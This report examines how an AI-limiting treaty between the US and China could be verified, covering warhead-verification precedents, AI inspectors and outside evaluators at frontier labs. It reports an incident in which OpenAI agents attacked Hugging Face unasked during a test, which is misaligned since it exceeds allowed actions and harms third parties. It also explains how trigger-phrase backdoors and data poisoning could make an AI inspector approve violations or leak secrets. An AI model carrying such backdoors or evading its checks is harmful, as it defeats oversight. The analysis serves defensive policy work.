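Inspectors would normally authenticate a detector by testing it on samples they had checked themselves. They cannot check a sample taken from the host's weapons without learning its secrets, so they have to use unclassified samples that may be very different from the weapons material. Langner and colleagues suggested a partial solution, an electronic simulator that feeds the equipment artificial signals controlled by the inspectors. They still considered gaining confidence that the system was working properly to be one of the greatest challenges.

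Secrecy also made the prototypes difficult to repair. Some faults appeared only in secure mode, which gave no diagnostic information, so the engineers spent a long time looking for the causes. Langner and colleagues considered giving the host private access to error codes, but the inspecting party would then need proof that nobody could use that connection to tamper with the result. An AI inspector that can report only "pass" or "fail" would be similarly hard to debug.

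Britain and Norway tried to build a barrier under easier conditions, since they are allies and chose to check only whether plutonium had the composition used in weapons. Norway has no nuclear weapons and is not allowed to learn how to make them, so the engineers used no secret information in the design. According to Hoibraten (2011), each country built a prototype from the same plans. The two governments' paper *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports tests on samples of several hundred grams of plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012. The team improved the analysis and tested it again in 2014.

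Norway and the United Kingdom wrote the device's software twice to see which version would be easier to authenticate. One version was in Ada, which people can read fairly easily but another program must translate into machine instructions. The other was in assembly code, which is harder to read but closer to the machine's own instructions. The two countries describe the result only as a research tool. Representatives of a dozen other countries agreed at a workshop in 2011 that devices both sides could trust still needed major development.

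Britain and Norway also found that a good detector is not enough. In a 2010 exercise, the British hosts refused for security reasons to explain how the warhead containers were built, so the Norwegian inspectors couldn't judge whether the hosts could fool the detector. The inspectors never settled on an inspection plan.

*Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* proposes that the host supply the electronics that handle secret data and the inspecting party supply the program that runs on them. Each side also has its own equipment for receiving the result. This makes cheating harder, because neither side controls the whole device. But the host still has to check that the foreign program doesn't leak secrets, and the inspecting party has to check that the host's circuits actually run it.

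### Never measuring the secret

Physicists at Princeton proposed a way to compare warheads without recording their secret designs. The method uses bubble detectors, small tubes of gel where passing neutrons leave visible bubbles. The detectors contain no electronics for anyone to tamper with.

The host provides a reference warhead that both sides accept as real and another that it claims is identical. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 neutrons pass through the reference warhead to one detector and 600 to a second. The host has already secretly put 700 bubbles in the first detector and 400 in the second. After the exposure both contain about 1,000, so the inspector sees a uniform picture that would look the same for any design.

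A host with a fake warhead could prepare a different set of detectors to match it. *ZKPs* (2020), a survey of zero-knowledge methods, explains that, to prevent this, the host has to supply two sealed sets. If the inspector decides which set goes with which warhead, a set made for the fake has a 50% chance of being placed behind the reference warhead, where the mismatch would show in the image. After 16 rounds, a cheating host would have one chance in 65,536 of escaping detection.

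A fake that differed only slightly would still be hard to spot with a single detector. If a detector should contain 1,000 bubbles, chance will often change the count by about 30, so a count of 950 is only weak evidence of a fake. If 100 detectors each fall 50 short, the total is 5,000 below the expected 100,000, while chance would typically change it by only about 300.

The Princeton team tried the method on test objects and published the results in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016). The Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads* quotes the team's claim that "sensitive information is never measured and so does not need to be hidden".

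A rival method puts a filter of secret thickness in the neutron beam, so that the detector records only the combined effect of the filter and the weapon part. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) used data from a real five-minute neutron measurement to simulate different combinations of part and filter. The results were statistically identical, so an inspector could not have worked out the part's thickness.

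Both methods need a genuine warhead as a reference, but an inspector who may not look inside cannot be sure that the one the host supplies is genuine. Small differences between weapons of the same design could also cause false alarms. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017), an earlier simulation study of the filter method, left the effect of these differences for later research. If a weapon does not match the reference, the picture is no longer uniform and may reveal something about the design.

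### China's neural network for warheads

*Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm* (2025), by Lyu, Lyu and colleagues at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, proposes replacing the reference warhead with a trained neural network. The system is an early AI inspector, though much simpler than a language model that reads a data center's records.

In their simulation, a source fires neutrons at a warhead 30 centimetres away. The neutrons have enough energy to split uranium-235, which sustains a bomb's chain reaction, but too little to split much uranium-238. The splitting releases more neutrons, which pass through a polyethylene plate with 400 holes, 60% of which the host has plugged in a pattern it keeps secret. Behind the plate, 1,024 bubble detectors count the neutrons. The plate keeps the counts from revealing that the object is round, but a warhead with too little uranium-235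 still releases noticeably fewer neutrons.

Lyu and colleagues simulated many warheads and plates and trained the network to output 1 if the object contained enough material for a chain reaction and 0 if it didn't. Their public example contains 12 kilograms of uranium, 96% of it uranium-235. In one fake, only 49% of the uranium is uranium-235, and a second fake is missing four kilograms.

The network also accepted loose pieces of uranium with the same mass and composition as a warhead. Lyu and colleagues consider this a success because it suggests that the network responds to the material and not to the secret design. But it would be a serious weakness in a treaty that counts warheads, since a host could hand over spare uranium and keep the weapon.

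The paper reports no experiment with real nuclear material and gives no error rate. The Star's *China unveils world's first AI nuke inspector* (2025) describes the system's accuracy as extremely high, but says the developers had not yet convinced Chinese military leaders that it would not leak secrets, or persuaded other countries to use it.

Lyu and colleagues illustrate the protocol with the same 16 rounds and one chance in 65,536. That calculation holds if the rounds are independent, but a neural network's errors may not be. A network that misclassifies a certain fake as a warhead behind one plate may well do the same behind the next fifteen.

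Lyu and colleagues criticise information barriers because both sides have to trust that complex electronics contain no back doors. Their own scheme protects the host better, since its electronics receive only scrambled counts, but the inspecting party still has to trust the computer and the neural network. They propose that both sides run the simulations, train the network together and seal it. Training it on China's real designs would require showing foreign experts simulations of those designs. If the two sides trained it on public designs instead, they could not be sure that it worked on real ones.

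### The H20 dispute

Each of the barriers above performed at most a few simple checks. An Nvidia H100 has 80 billion transistors, which makes it much harder to establish that nothing is hidden inside.

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, a chip designed to comply with American limits on exports to China. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for tracking features in exported chips. It also cited claims that the technology to locate chips and disable them remotely was ready, but it published no technical evidence. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors and said building in a remote off switch would be a gift to hackers.

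The best-known proposal in Congress was the Chip Security Act, which members of both houses introduced in May 2025. Within 180 days of becoming law, it would require advanced chips to have a way to verify their location before they are exported. One method, which needs no hidden function, is for a server to send the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a built-in key and returns while the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the signal gets there and back within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. The check gives the chip's rough location but no information about what it is doing.

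A location check could help an AI agreement by making it harder to move chips to a secret site. But one government was proposing to impose it on another country's data centers, and the regulator cited that as a reason for suspicion. Beijing also wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, so outsiders can't tell how much of the complaint was fear rather than industrial policy.

Nvidia could deny the accusation but could not disprove it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal for small security blocks that would stop a chip from working without a valid license. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, about one two-millionth of the number in an H100. A hidden off switch would need no more room than that. Cankaya therefore advises a government to distrust any processor made abroad, even after inspecting it. His sealed room lets each side rely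 only on its own computers.

### A rival's monitor in each country's data centers

A monitor that the United States trusted would probably face more suspicion in China than the H20 did. Nvidia would lose a lot of business if someone found a back door in its chips, but an intelligence agency that hid one in a monitor would have much less to lose. A Chinese company that distrusts the H20 can also buy another chip, but if the treaty requires a monitor that Washington trusts, the company can't replace it with a Chinese one.

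China would know that the monitor was there and what it was supposed to send. Chinese engineers could keep it off the network used for the data center's work and record every message it sent. An AI chip, however, can't be kept away from secrets because it handles the data center's most sensitive work. If Beijing's main concern is undeclared functions, a declared monitor on a separate cable may be easier to accept than the public dispute suggests.

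In American data centers, the concern would be Chinese hardware. Since 2022 the United States has refused to approve new telecommunications equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE on national-security grounds. A Chinese-trusted monitor inside an American AI company would be the kind of equipment this policy aims to keep out. China already uses many American-designed AI chips, while American data centers use hardly any Chinese ones, so accepting a rival's hardware would be a bigger change for the United States.

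Ansari cites an estimate that building the monitoring into future chips would take 18 months to four years of development and another four years to get enough of the new chips into use, or roughly five and a half to eight years in total. He argues that the devices need not be impossible to tamper with if they reliably show that someone has tampered, much as the IAEA's seals do. This standard is more realistic, but it protects only the inspecting party, because a seal can show that the host opened a device but not that its maker put something inside before sealing it.

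Engineers have begun testing devices that work with existing chips. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo says it is building a trial system on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips that would recompute samples of the work. It adds that another company, Lucid Computing, is testing monitoring methods on H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat them and publishes the results, including the failures. These trials may show whether the methods withstand attack, but a rival government's engineers would have to take part to find out whether that government would accept them.

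### Who trains the inspector

An information barrier compares a measurement with a limit that people wrote down, using a few lines of code that an expert can read. An AI inspector's judgement comes from training, so both sides would have to trust that training even if the hardware were perfect.

The governments can easily check whose copy of the model is running, but deciding who should train it is harder. To check the copy, each government compares a hash of the model file it approved with a hash of the file in the sealed room. If the hashes match, the files are the same.

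| Who trains the inspector | What the host would fear | What the inspecting party would fear |
|---|---|---|
| The host | Little | That it overlooks the host's violations |
| The inspecting party | That it leaks secrets through its verdicts or invents violations | That the host gets hold of a copy and practises evading it |
| Both together | That the rival planted something in the training data | That the host planted something in the training data |
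| A company in a third country | That the rival has bribed or hacked the company | That the host has bribed or hacked the company |
| Nobody, because they use an existing public model | That the original developer, perhaps in the rival's country, left something in it | The same, and that the host practises evading it |

Joint training seems the fairest, and Lyu and colleagues also want it for warheads. Both governments could agree on the data and the code and run the same training separately. If they controlled every source of randomness, they would get identical files, which would prove that nobody had altered the model during training, but not that the data was clean. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute made models with up to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish in response to a particular phrase by planting about 250 documents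 in their training data. A hidden loyalty would be more complicated than that, but a language model's training data contains many millions of documents, and neither government could read them all.

Testing the finished model may not help. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues showed in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a classifier can plant a back door that no practical test of its answers would find. If a particular sequence of eight words from a vocabulary of 10,000 triggers the back door, for example, there are 10³² possible sequences, and trying a billion of them every second would take about three million billion years.

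Either side could get a trigger phrase to the inspector. A dishonest host could include the phrase in the records of a forbidden job, and the inspector would approve them. The inspecting party could act as an ordinary customer, send the phrase to a chatbot in the host's data center, and then ask to check that conversation. If the phrase made the inspector report on something else it had read, the short list of permitted answers would limit each leak to a few bits.

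Designers could try to disrupt triggers much as the Chinese scheme disrupts the warhead's image. A simple program that both sides had checked could reword each record before the inspector read it, which would break up a trigger that relies on an exact phrase. Rewording would also alter the evidence slightly, and it would not stop a trigger based on a subject, such as any mention of a certain laboratory.

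The inspecting party could also mix invented violations into the records and count how many the inspector caught. This test, similar to the simulator that Langner and colleagues proposed, would expose an inspector that was careless or biased in general, but not one that misbehaved only when it encountered its trigger.

Both sides would have to repeat these checks for every new version. The plutonium detector took more than eleven years to get from the first expert meetings to the demonstration at Sarov, partly because of budgets and politics. Luke thinks this was much too long and that staff turnover added to the delays. An AI inspector would probably need replacing every year or two to keep up with the models it examines.

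## Outside evaluators at frontier AI companies in 2025 and 2026

By December 2026, American AI developers had given the US government, the British government and private research groups access to unreleased models. The European Commission had gained a legal power to demand access. No American or Chinese developer had admitted inspectors from the other country.

### The developer's own government

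The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Commerce Department, tests whether advanced models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements with the office in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. Jurnalul, a Romanian newspaper, reported in May 2026 that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined them. By then, CAISI had carried out about 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, but American officials did not disclose which models.

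The companies signed voluntarily, but the pressure on them grew during 2026. Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from the public because of the model's skill at finding security flaws, and the White House was preparing to act as gatekeeper for similar models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). A draft executive order gave the government 90 days to review a model before release. After industry objections, President Trump signed an order in June that reduced the review period to 30 days, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

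In August the White House discussed its vetting rules with the largest developers but declined to publish them, as Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, calls the result "the functional equivalent of a licensing regime" and objects that Congress never authorised it.

OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that the US government is well suited to be an outside evaluator because it has classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computers that no private company can match. Those same resources would lead a Chinese developer to refuse evaluation by the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI's work also gives foreign governments little proof of compliance, since Beijing can't rely on tests that Washington keeps secret. And CAISI measures what a model can do, whereas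 an agreement might limit how much computation went into training it.

### Evaluators inside the company

For a review of Anthropic's risk report in 2025, METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, received internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several developers also gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem. METR could publish a developer's secrets only with that developer's approval.

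In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Two months later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower development so that safety work can keep up. As a first step, he wants every frontier developer to give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, these evaluators would check at the level of "nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same access on 12 September.

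Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the technical case for embedding evaluators. Outsiders used to test a model shortly before its release, but the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it. An agreement that limits training would also require early access, because a forbidden run would be over by the time anyone released the model.

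On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which they promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. By December, Anthropic and OpenAI had named theirs.

Anthropic opened its systems to six METR employees in October. They use Anthropic laptops and work in its offices, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, but banks can't choose or dismiss those inspectors.

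Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access. It has set up three levels of access, and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is on the lowest. SecureBio reviews a single chapter of a risk report and needs permission to publish its review. Evaluators on the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval.

OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so it is closer to a contractor than an inspector. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards. Apollo Research and Transluce have described their terms in detail, and those terms differ considerably from METR's at Anthropic.

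| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Continuing, from October 2026 | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| What it can see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Code, data and training results for agreed models and periods | A handful of models, their raw chains of thought and selected safety tests |
| What the company can keep back | Customer data, legal advice, model architecture | Anything that would be infeasible to share, a security risk or a loss of intellectual property | Anything beyond the agreed material |
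| What it can publish | Its findings, with narrow redactions that it can dispute in public | Two reports, with confidential evidence removed on request | Results on released models only, with confidential details removed on request |

Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves each person Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The six-week pilot runs into January 2027, so its report could not appear in 2026.

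Apollo can speak only to employees OpenAI has approved, although it can suggest others. It can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

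Mowshowitz (2026) judges in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the program plausibly meets the White House accord but falls short of Altman's pledge. That seems right, and it means a company can satisfy the accord with assessors whose access it controls.

Much of the bargaining was about trade secrets. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, though Anthropic later became more flexible, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. But a company's most valuable secrets may also be the evidence that its model is dangerous. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists information about computing and training among the things it cannot make public, and an inspector checking a limit on training would need that information.

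Evaluators can also attract spies. METR disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole a key to its accounts for public AI models and later probed its internet-facing systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Anthropic and OpenAI reduce this risk by making evaluators use company equipment on company premises.

### An ally's government

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested American models since before most private evaluators could. In April 2024 the British and American governments signed an agreement to work together on such tests, and late that year the institute and its American counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

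The institute went further in 2025, when it attacked the safeguards meant to stop people from using OpenAI's models to make biological weapons. OpenAI said it had provided prototypes of the safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, and the chains of thought of the model that monitored for misuse. The institute sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI gave British officials material that could help an attacker because it expected their attacks to reveal flaws it could fix before criminals found them.

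Testing of this kind shows how a model and its safeguards behave. It doesn't require a company to hand over its weights or training data, or to account for its chips. The companies decide what to provide, since no British law obliges an American developer to submit an unreleased model. Early on, several didn't submit theirs, and in April 2024 Politico reported that the institute was struggling to get access to models before release.

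An ally's inspectors may still have an interest in the secrets they see. Iraq raised this concern about American members of UNSCOM, though they came from an adversary. Unlike China, Britain has few companies that could use a stolen training method to overtake OpenAI, and it already exchanges intelligence with Washington that is far more sensitive than training methods.

### A foreign regulator with legal powers

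Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, wherever the developers are based. It can begin by asking for documents. If they don't show whether a company is obeying the law, or if the Commission needs to investigate a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means.

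Under the EU AI Act, a developer that refuses an evaluation can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Officials must protect trade secrets, but the developer has no right to choose the evaluators, unlike when it works with METR or Apollo.

Developers must also record how much computation they used to train a model and give the figure to the Commission on request. American companies therefore already have to disclose to a foreign authority the quantity that an agreement between the United States and China might limit. Developers report the figure themselves, so the Commission would need records from the data center to check it.

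*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) considers requiring companies to list every chip, server and cooling system in a data center, as states list their nuclear material for the IAEA. Krawec rates the feasibility as low because no international body can compel companies to report. She thinks companies might be more willing to submit the lists if the body kept them confidential.

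American officials and firms have objected to the European rules for reasons other than espionage. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the United States would not accept foreign governments tightening the rules on American technology companies. In July, Meta refused to sign the code of practice that explains how to comply with the EU AI Act, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

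Most other large American developers signed. Access to the European market is a good reason to sign, as access to the British market was for American drug makers. A company can still avoid the rules by leaving Europe, but that would be expensive.

Beijing has no such hold over OpenAI or Anthropic, which don't offer their services in mainland China. An agreement would have to give them another reason to accept Chinese-trusted inspection, probably an order from their own government.

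### What developers say they have lost

American developers already accuse Chinese firms of taking their work, mostly through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. In February 2026 OpenAI complained to a US House committee that Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, were using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" for distillation. Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to the Chinese developer MiniMax.

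These figures appear in Mahmood (2026), *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, testimony from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda. Mahmood argues that Chinese models trail American ones so consistently, by about seven months, that independent invention is unlikely to explain the gap. But a steady gap could also result from limits on chip exports, or from Chinese researchers learning from published work. The accusers also compete with the companies they accuse. Even so, a committee report concluded in 2025 that DeepSeek had very probably used unlawful distillation to build its model R1.

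Distillation shows that a model's output is valuable in bulk, but it happens through the same service that ordinary customers use, so it isn't evidence that inspectors would steal. Developers usually hide the raw chain of thought from customers, partly to make distillation harder, and an evaluator who reads it sees better training material than a distiller can buy.

The best-documented theft is more worrying for inspection, because anyone who inspects a data center would learn some of the same things the thief took. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. He had taken more than 2,000 pages, including information on how Google runs its AI data centers, and boasted that he would help build a similar system suited to China. Ding was also an employee under contract, and American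 courts could punish him.

Mahmood also worries about the many researchers at American laboratories who studied in China, because Chinese law requires citizens to help state intelligence. About 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions have a Chinese undergraduate degree. The companies evidently think their work is worth the risk, and they can choose whom to hire and limit what each person sees. They would have much less control over an official chosen by Beijing.

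The public evidence for the fear of stolen weights is weaker. Mahmood cites a report in which insiders say that foreign states regularly steal them, but this is the insiders' belief, not a documented theft. Anthropic's security chief said in 2023 that he spent almost half his time protecting the single file that holds the model weights.

### China and the rival's inspectors

Chinese regulators have more legal power over training than American ones. China's rules for generative AI, in force since 2023, let regulators examine training data and algorithms, and require the officials involved to keep commercial secrets. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that the rules apply to companies that offer an AI service to the public in mainland China, so a company that trains a model only for its own use, or just publishes the weights for others to download, may fall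 outside them.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 covers models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or escape from test environments. It recommends that developers check safety during training, but it is not binding. Neither the framework nor China's binding rules provide for an independent evaluator to work inside a company on a continuing basis. Outside oversight during training is therefore possible in China, but the state conducts it and chooses when.

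Beijing has not taken a position on embedded evaluators. On 14 September, a Foreign Ministry spokesman who was asked about the calls to slow development criticised threat narratives and "vicious competition". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a state newspaper, describing Amodei's essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI through technological barriers. The essay gave Beijing grounds for suspicion by combining the proposal for slower development with tighter limits on chip sales to China and measures against distillation. Zhao expects China to weigh the safety benefits of any such proposal against its effect on competition.

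Amodei wants an eventual agreement with China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of agreement, from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons to a complete pause. The third is a limit on how fast AI systems can improve their successors, and the article objects that nobody can measure that speed from outside a data center. Embedded evaluators could see such work, but Amodei proposes them for each company, not as inspectors for a rival.

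American officials have tested Chinese models without anyone's permission. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek models, whose weights anyone can download. CAISI could measure the models' abilities and security flaws but could not check what happened in DeepSeek's data centers.

### Would an AI inspector change the answer?

Law, nationality, secrecy agreements and the power to end the arrangement each helped make access acceptable, in different combinations. European access rests on law and a valuable market. For private evaluators, the company's control mattered most, because the company chose the organisation, could screen its staff and could remove secrets from the report. Nationality mattered less than might be expected, since OpenAI admitted Apollo Research, which began in London, on similar terms to the American groups.

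An AI inspector in a sealed room would give the host similar control over what gets out. It would also be much less useful for distillation than a customer account. If each of the 16 million exchanges Anthropic counted holds 500 words, or about 5,000 bits after compression, an inspector limited to 1,000 pass-or-fail verdicts a day would need about 220,000 years to send out the same amount of data.

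An AI inspector that can answer only "pass" or "fail" could also end disputes over redactions, because there would be no report to redact. But outside evaluators are useful because they find and explain problems that nobody had thought to look for. Von Arx wants them to interview employees because employees point out blind spots. A pass/fail inspector could not find or explain such problems, so it is a poor substitute for METR. It is better suited to checking compliance with a narrow rule on computation.

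If OpenAI dislikes Transluce's next request, it can refuse and accept some bad publicity. Rivals would find it harder to give a host that freedom in a treaty, because the other side would have little assurance if the host could reject any inspector or end the inspections at will. Existing treaties compromise on this, for example by letting a state refuse particular IAEA inspectors. In 2023 Iran used that right to bar several of the agency's most experienced ones.

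A machine would make such a compromise easier, since the host could reject a version of the software without insulting anyone or losing an experienced inspector. But if the host rejected every version, the inspecting party would have no inspector, and if the host had to accept one, it would be running a rival's program that it could not fully check. American companies have not admitted any outsider on those terms. Even the European Commission, which can insist on access, has no right to leave its own equipment running inside a data center.

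## Getting approval at home in Washington and Beijing

An American president would have to win over senators, agencies and probably judges before ordering OpenAI or Anthropic to admit a Chinese-trusted inspector. A Chinese leader has no independent legislature to persuade, but Chinese law treats a wide range of technical information as a state security matter.

### Sixty-seven senators

Under the US Constitution, a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators present. If all 100 attend, that means 67 votes, so 34 senators can block it.

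Presidents have two ways around this rule. Congress can approve an agreement by simple majorities in both houses, as it did in 1972 for an interim deal that froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers. A president can instead make a commitment on his own authority, but the next president can drop it. President Obama never submitted the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran to the Senate, and President Trump left it in 2018. A rival that opened its data centers in return for such a commitment could rely on it only until the next election.

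A 1961 law limits the second option by forbidding the government to commit the United States to reducing or limiting its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner" without a treaty or an act of Congress. Nobody has settled whether a cap on AI training would count. The more strongly a president argued that frontier AI threatens national security, the harder it would be to claim that limiting it has no military significance.

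A commitment by the president alone would also not give foreign inspectors the right to enter a private data center. Congress would have to pass a law compelling companies to admit them, so a president who avoided the two-thirds vote would still need majorities in both houses.

### Three precedents

The Senate has considered three agreements that would let international inspectors into American facilities, with very different results.

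| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | IAEA Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate decision | 74 to 26 in favor, April 1997 | 48 in favor and 51 against, October 1999 | Approved without a roll call, March 2004 |
| Access for inspectors | Routine visits to declared plants, and challenge inspections of any site | A search of up to 1,000 square kilometres around a suspicious event | Short-notice visits to civilian nuclear sites and related locations |
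| What the United States kept back | The president can refuse an inspection, and samples stay in the country | Nothing, because it never joined | Anything with direct national-security significance |

President Clinton won the Senate vote on the chemical weapons treaty with all 45 Democrats and 29 of the 55 Republicans. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, opposed the treaty and had long wanted to abolish the government's separate arms control agency. Six days before the vote, Clinton announced that he would merge the agency into the State Department, which many people saw as one of the concessions he made to get the treaty approved.

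The Senate attached 28 conditions. One barred sending samples taken in the United States to foreign laboratories, and another required a search warrant whenever a company refused to let inspectors in. The Senate struck out five tougher conditions that Helms's side wanted. One of these would have barred inspectors from countries that sponsored terrorism or had broken American nonproliferation law. Another would have required the president to certify that American intelligence could reliably detect a one-tonne stockpile.

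The 1998 law that implemented the treaty went further than the conditions by letting the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. The treaty itself gives a host no right to refuse a challenge inspection. This conflict has not been tested because no country has requested a challenge inspection. Other members could adopt the same exception, and the American government would then have weak grounds to object if it suspected them of cheating.

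The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty had far better monitoring than was possible in 1963. Its designers planned a network of 337 stations and laboratories, and an inspection needed 30 votes from a 51-member executive council. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty this time. Opponents argued that a cheater could still hide very small tests and that the United States might one day need tests to keep its warheads reliable. Only four Republican senators voted for it.

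The Senate's leaders announced on 1 October that the vote would take place within two weeks, and 62 senators signed a letter asking to postpone it. Opponents of an AI agreement could likewise rush a vote if they see that the president lacks the support to win it.

The Additional Protocol gives the IAEA more information and wider access than its older agreements do. The American version excludes any case where the agency would gain access to "activities with direct national security significance", or to associated places and information, and the United States decides for itself what qualifies. The American version also allows managed access elsewhere.

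Senators could approve this easily because nobody needed the agency to prove anything about the United States, which is allowed to have nuclear weapons. Washington joined mainly to encourage other countries to accept the same inspections. An AI agreement would limit the United States itself, but the exclusion would let it move forbidden training to a site it called military. China would presumably want the exclusion too.

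The Senate voted on the Chemical Weapons Convention more than four years after the United States signed it, and inspections of American companies began three years after the vote. The United States signed the Additional Protocol on nuclear inspections in June 1998, but it took effect only in January 2009. A similar delay for an AI agreement would outlast several generations of models and AI inspectors.

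### Warrants, secrets and exports

Even with the Senate's approval, a foreign inspector would meet three obstacles in American law.

The Fourth Amendment protects companies as well as people from unreasonable searches. The Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that government safety inspectors need a warrant if a business refuses to admit them. A judge can issue one for a routine visit if the inspectors chose the site under a neutral plan. For challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Senate required a criminal warrant, which needs probable cause that a crime has occurred. If China asked for a similar inspection of an American data center, its evidence might come from a spy, and Beijing would be unlikely to show it to an American judge.

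A warrant normally covers one search, so it is a poor fit for a permanent tap on a data center's cables. Congress could instead pass a law requiring frontier developers to accept inspection, as it has for mines and gun dealers, which courts treat as closely regulated businesses. But the developers' customers have their own privacy rights, and somebody would probably sue if a foreign-trusted machine read their conversations.

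Classified work is a simpler obstacle. A treaty doesn't declassify it, and a Chinese official can't get an American security clearance, so the US government would have to approve each disclosure or keep the inspector away from the work.

The third obstacle is export law. If a company in California shows controlled technology to a Chinese citizen who isn't a permanent US resident, the Commerce Department treats this as an export to China, known as a deemed export. Letting that person look at source code can count as an export. A human inspector would therefore need a license, or an exemption like the existing one for official inspections under the chemical treaty.

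In January 2025 the department extended the controls to the weights of the largest closed models, but in May it announced that it would not enforce the rule. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a possible way around their cybersecurity safeguards. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality quickly enough and withdrew the models for everyone. By the beginning of July the department had reversed its ban on Fable 5.

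Graylin and Rosenwasser, who oppose the controls, argue that such an order locks most engineers at American laboratories out of their own models, because up to 70% of the technical staff at leading laboratories are foreign-born. This overstates the effect, since many of those employees are now American citizens. But an administration that was willing to cut off Anthropic's foreign employees, even briefly, would find it hard to explain why a Chinese inspector should have access.

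An AI inspector would make the deemed-export rule less of an obstacle. The rule concerns what a foreign person learns, and a foreign person would learn very little from a machine that stays in a sealed room and sends out one word. The Chinese technicians who installed it would still need supervision.

Export law would be a bigger problem for the American-trusted inspector in China. The American computer in Cankaya's sealed room would need fast AI chips, so the United States would have to send some to a building in China, perhaps along with an American model. In November 2026 Trump said that he wanted China to get only "older chips", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Few chips would be needed, and the inspecting party could guard them, but members of Congress who want tighter controls would probably object to any exception.

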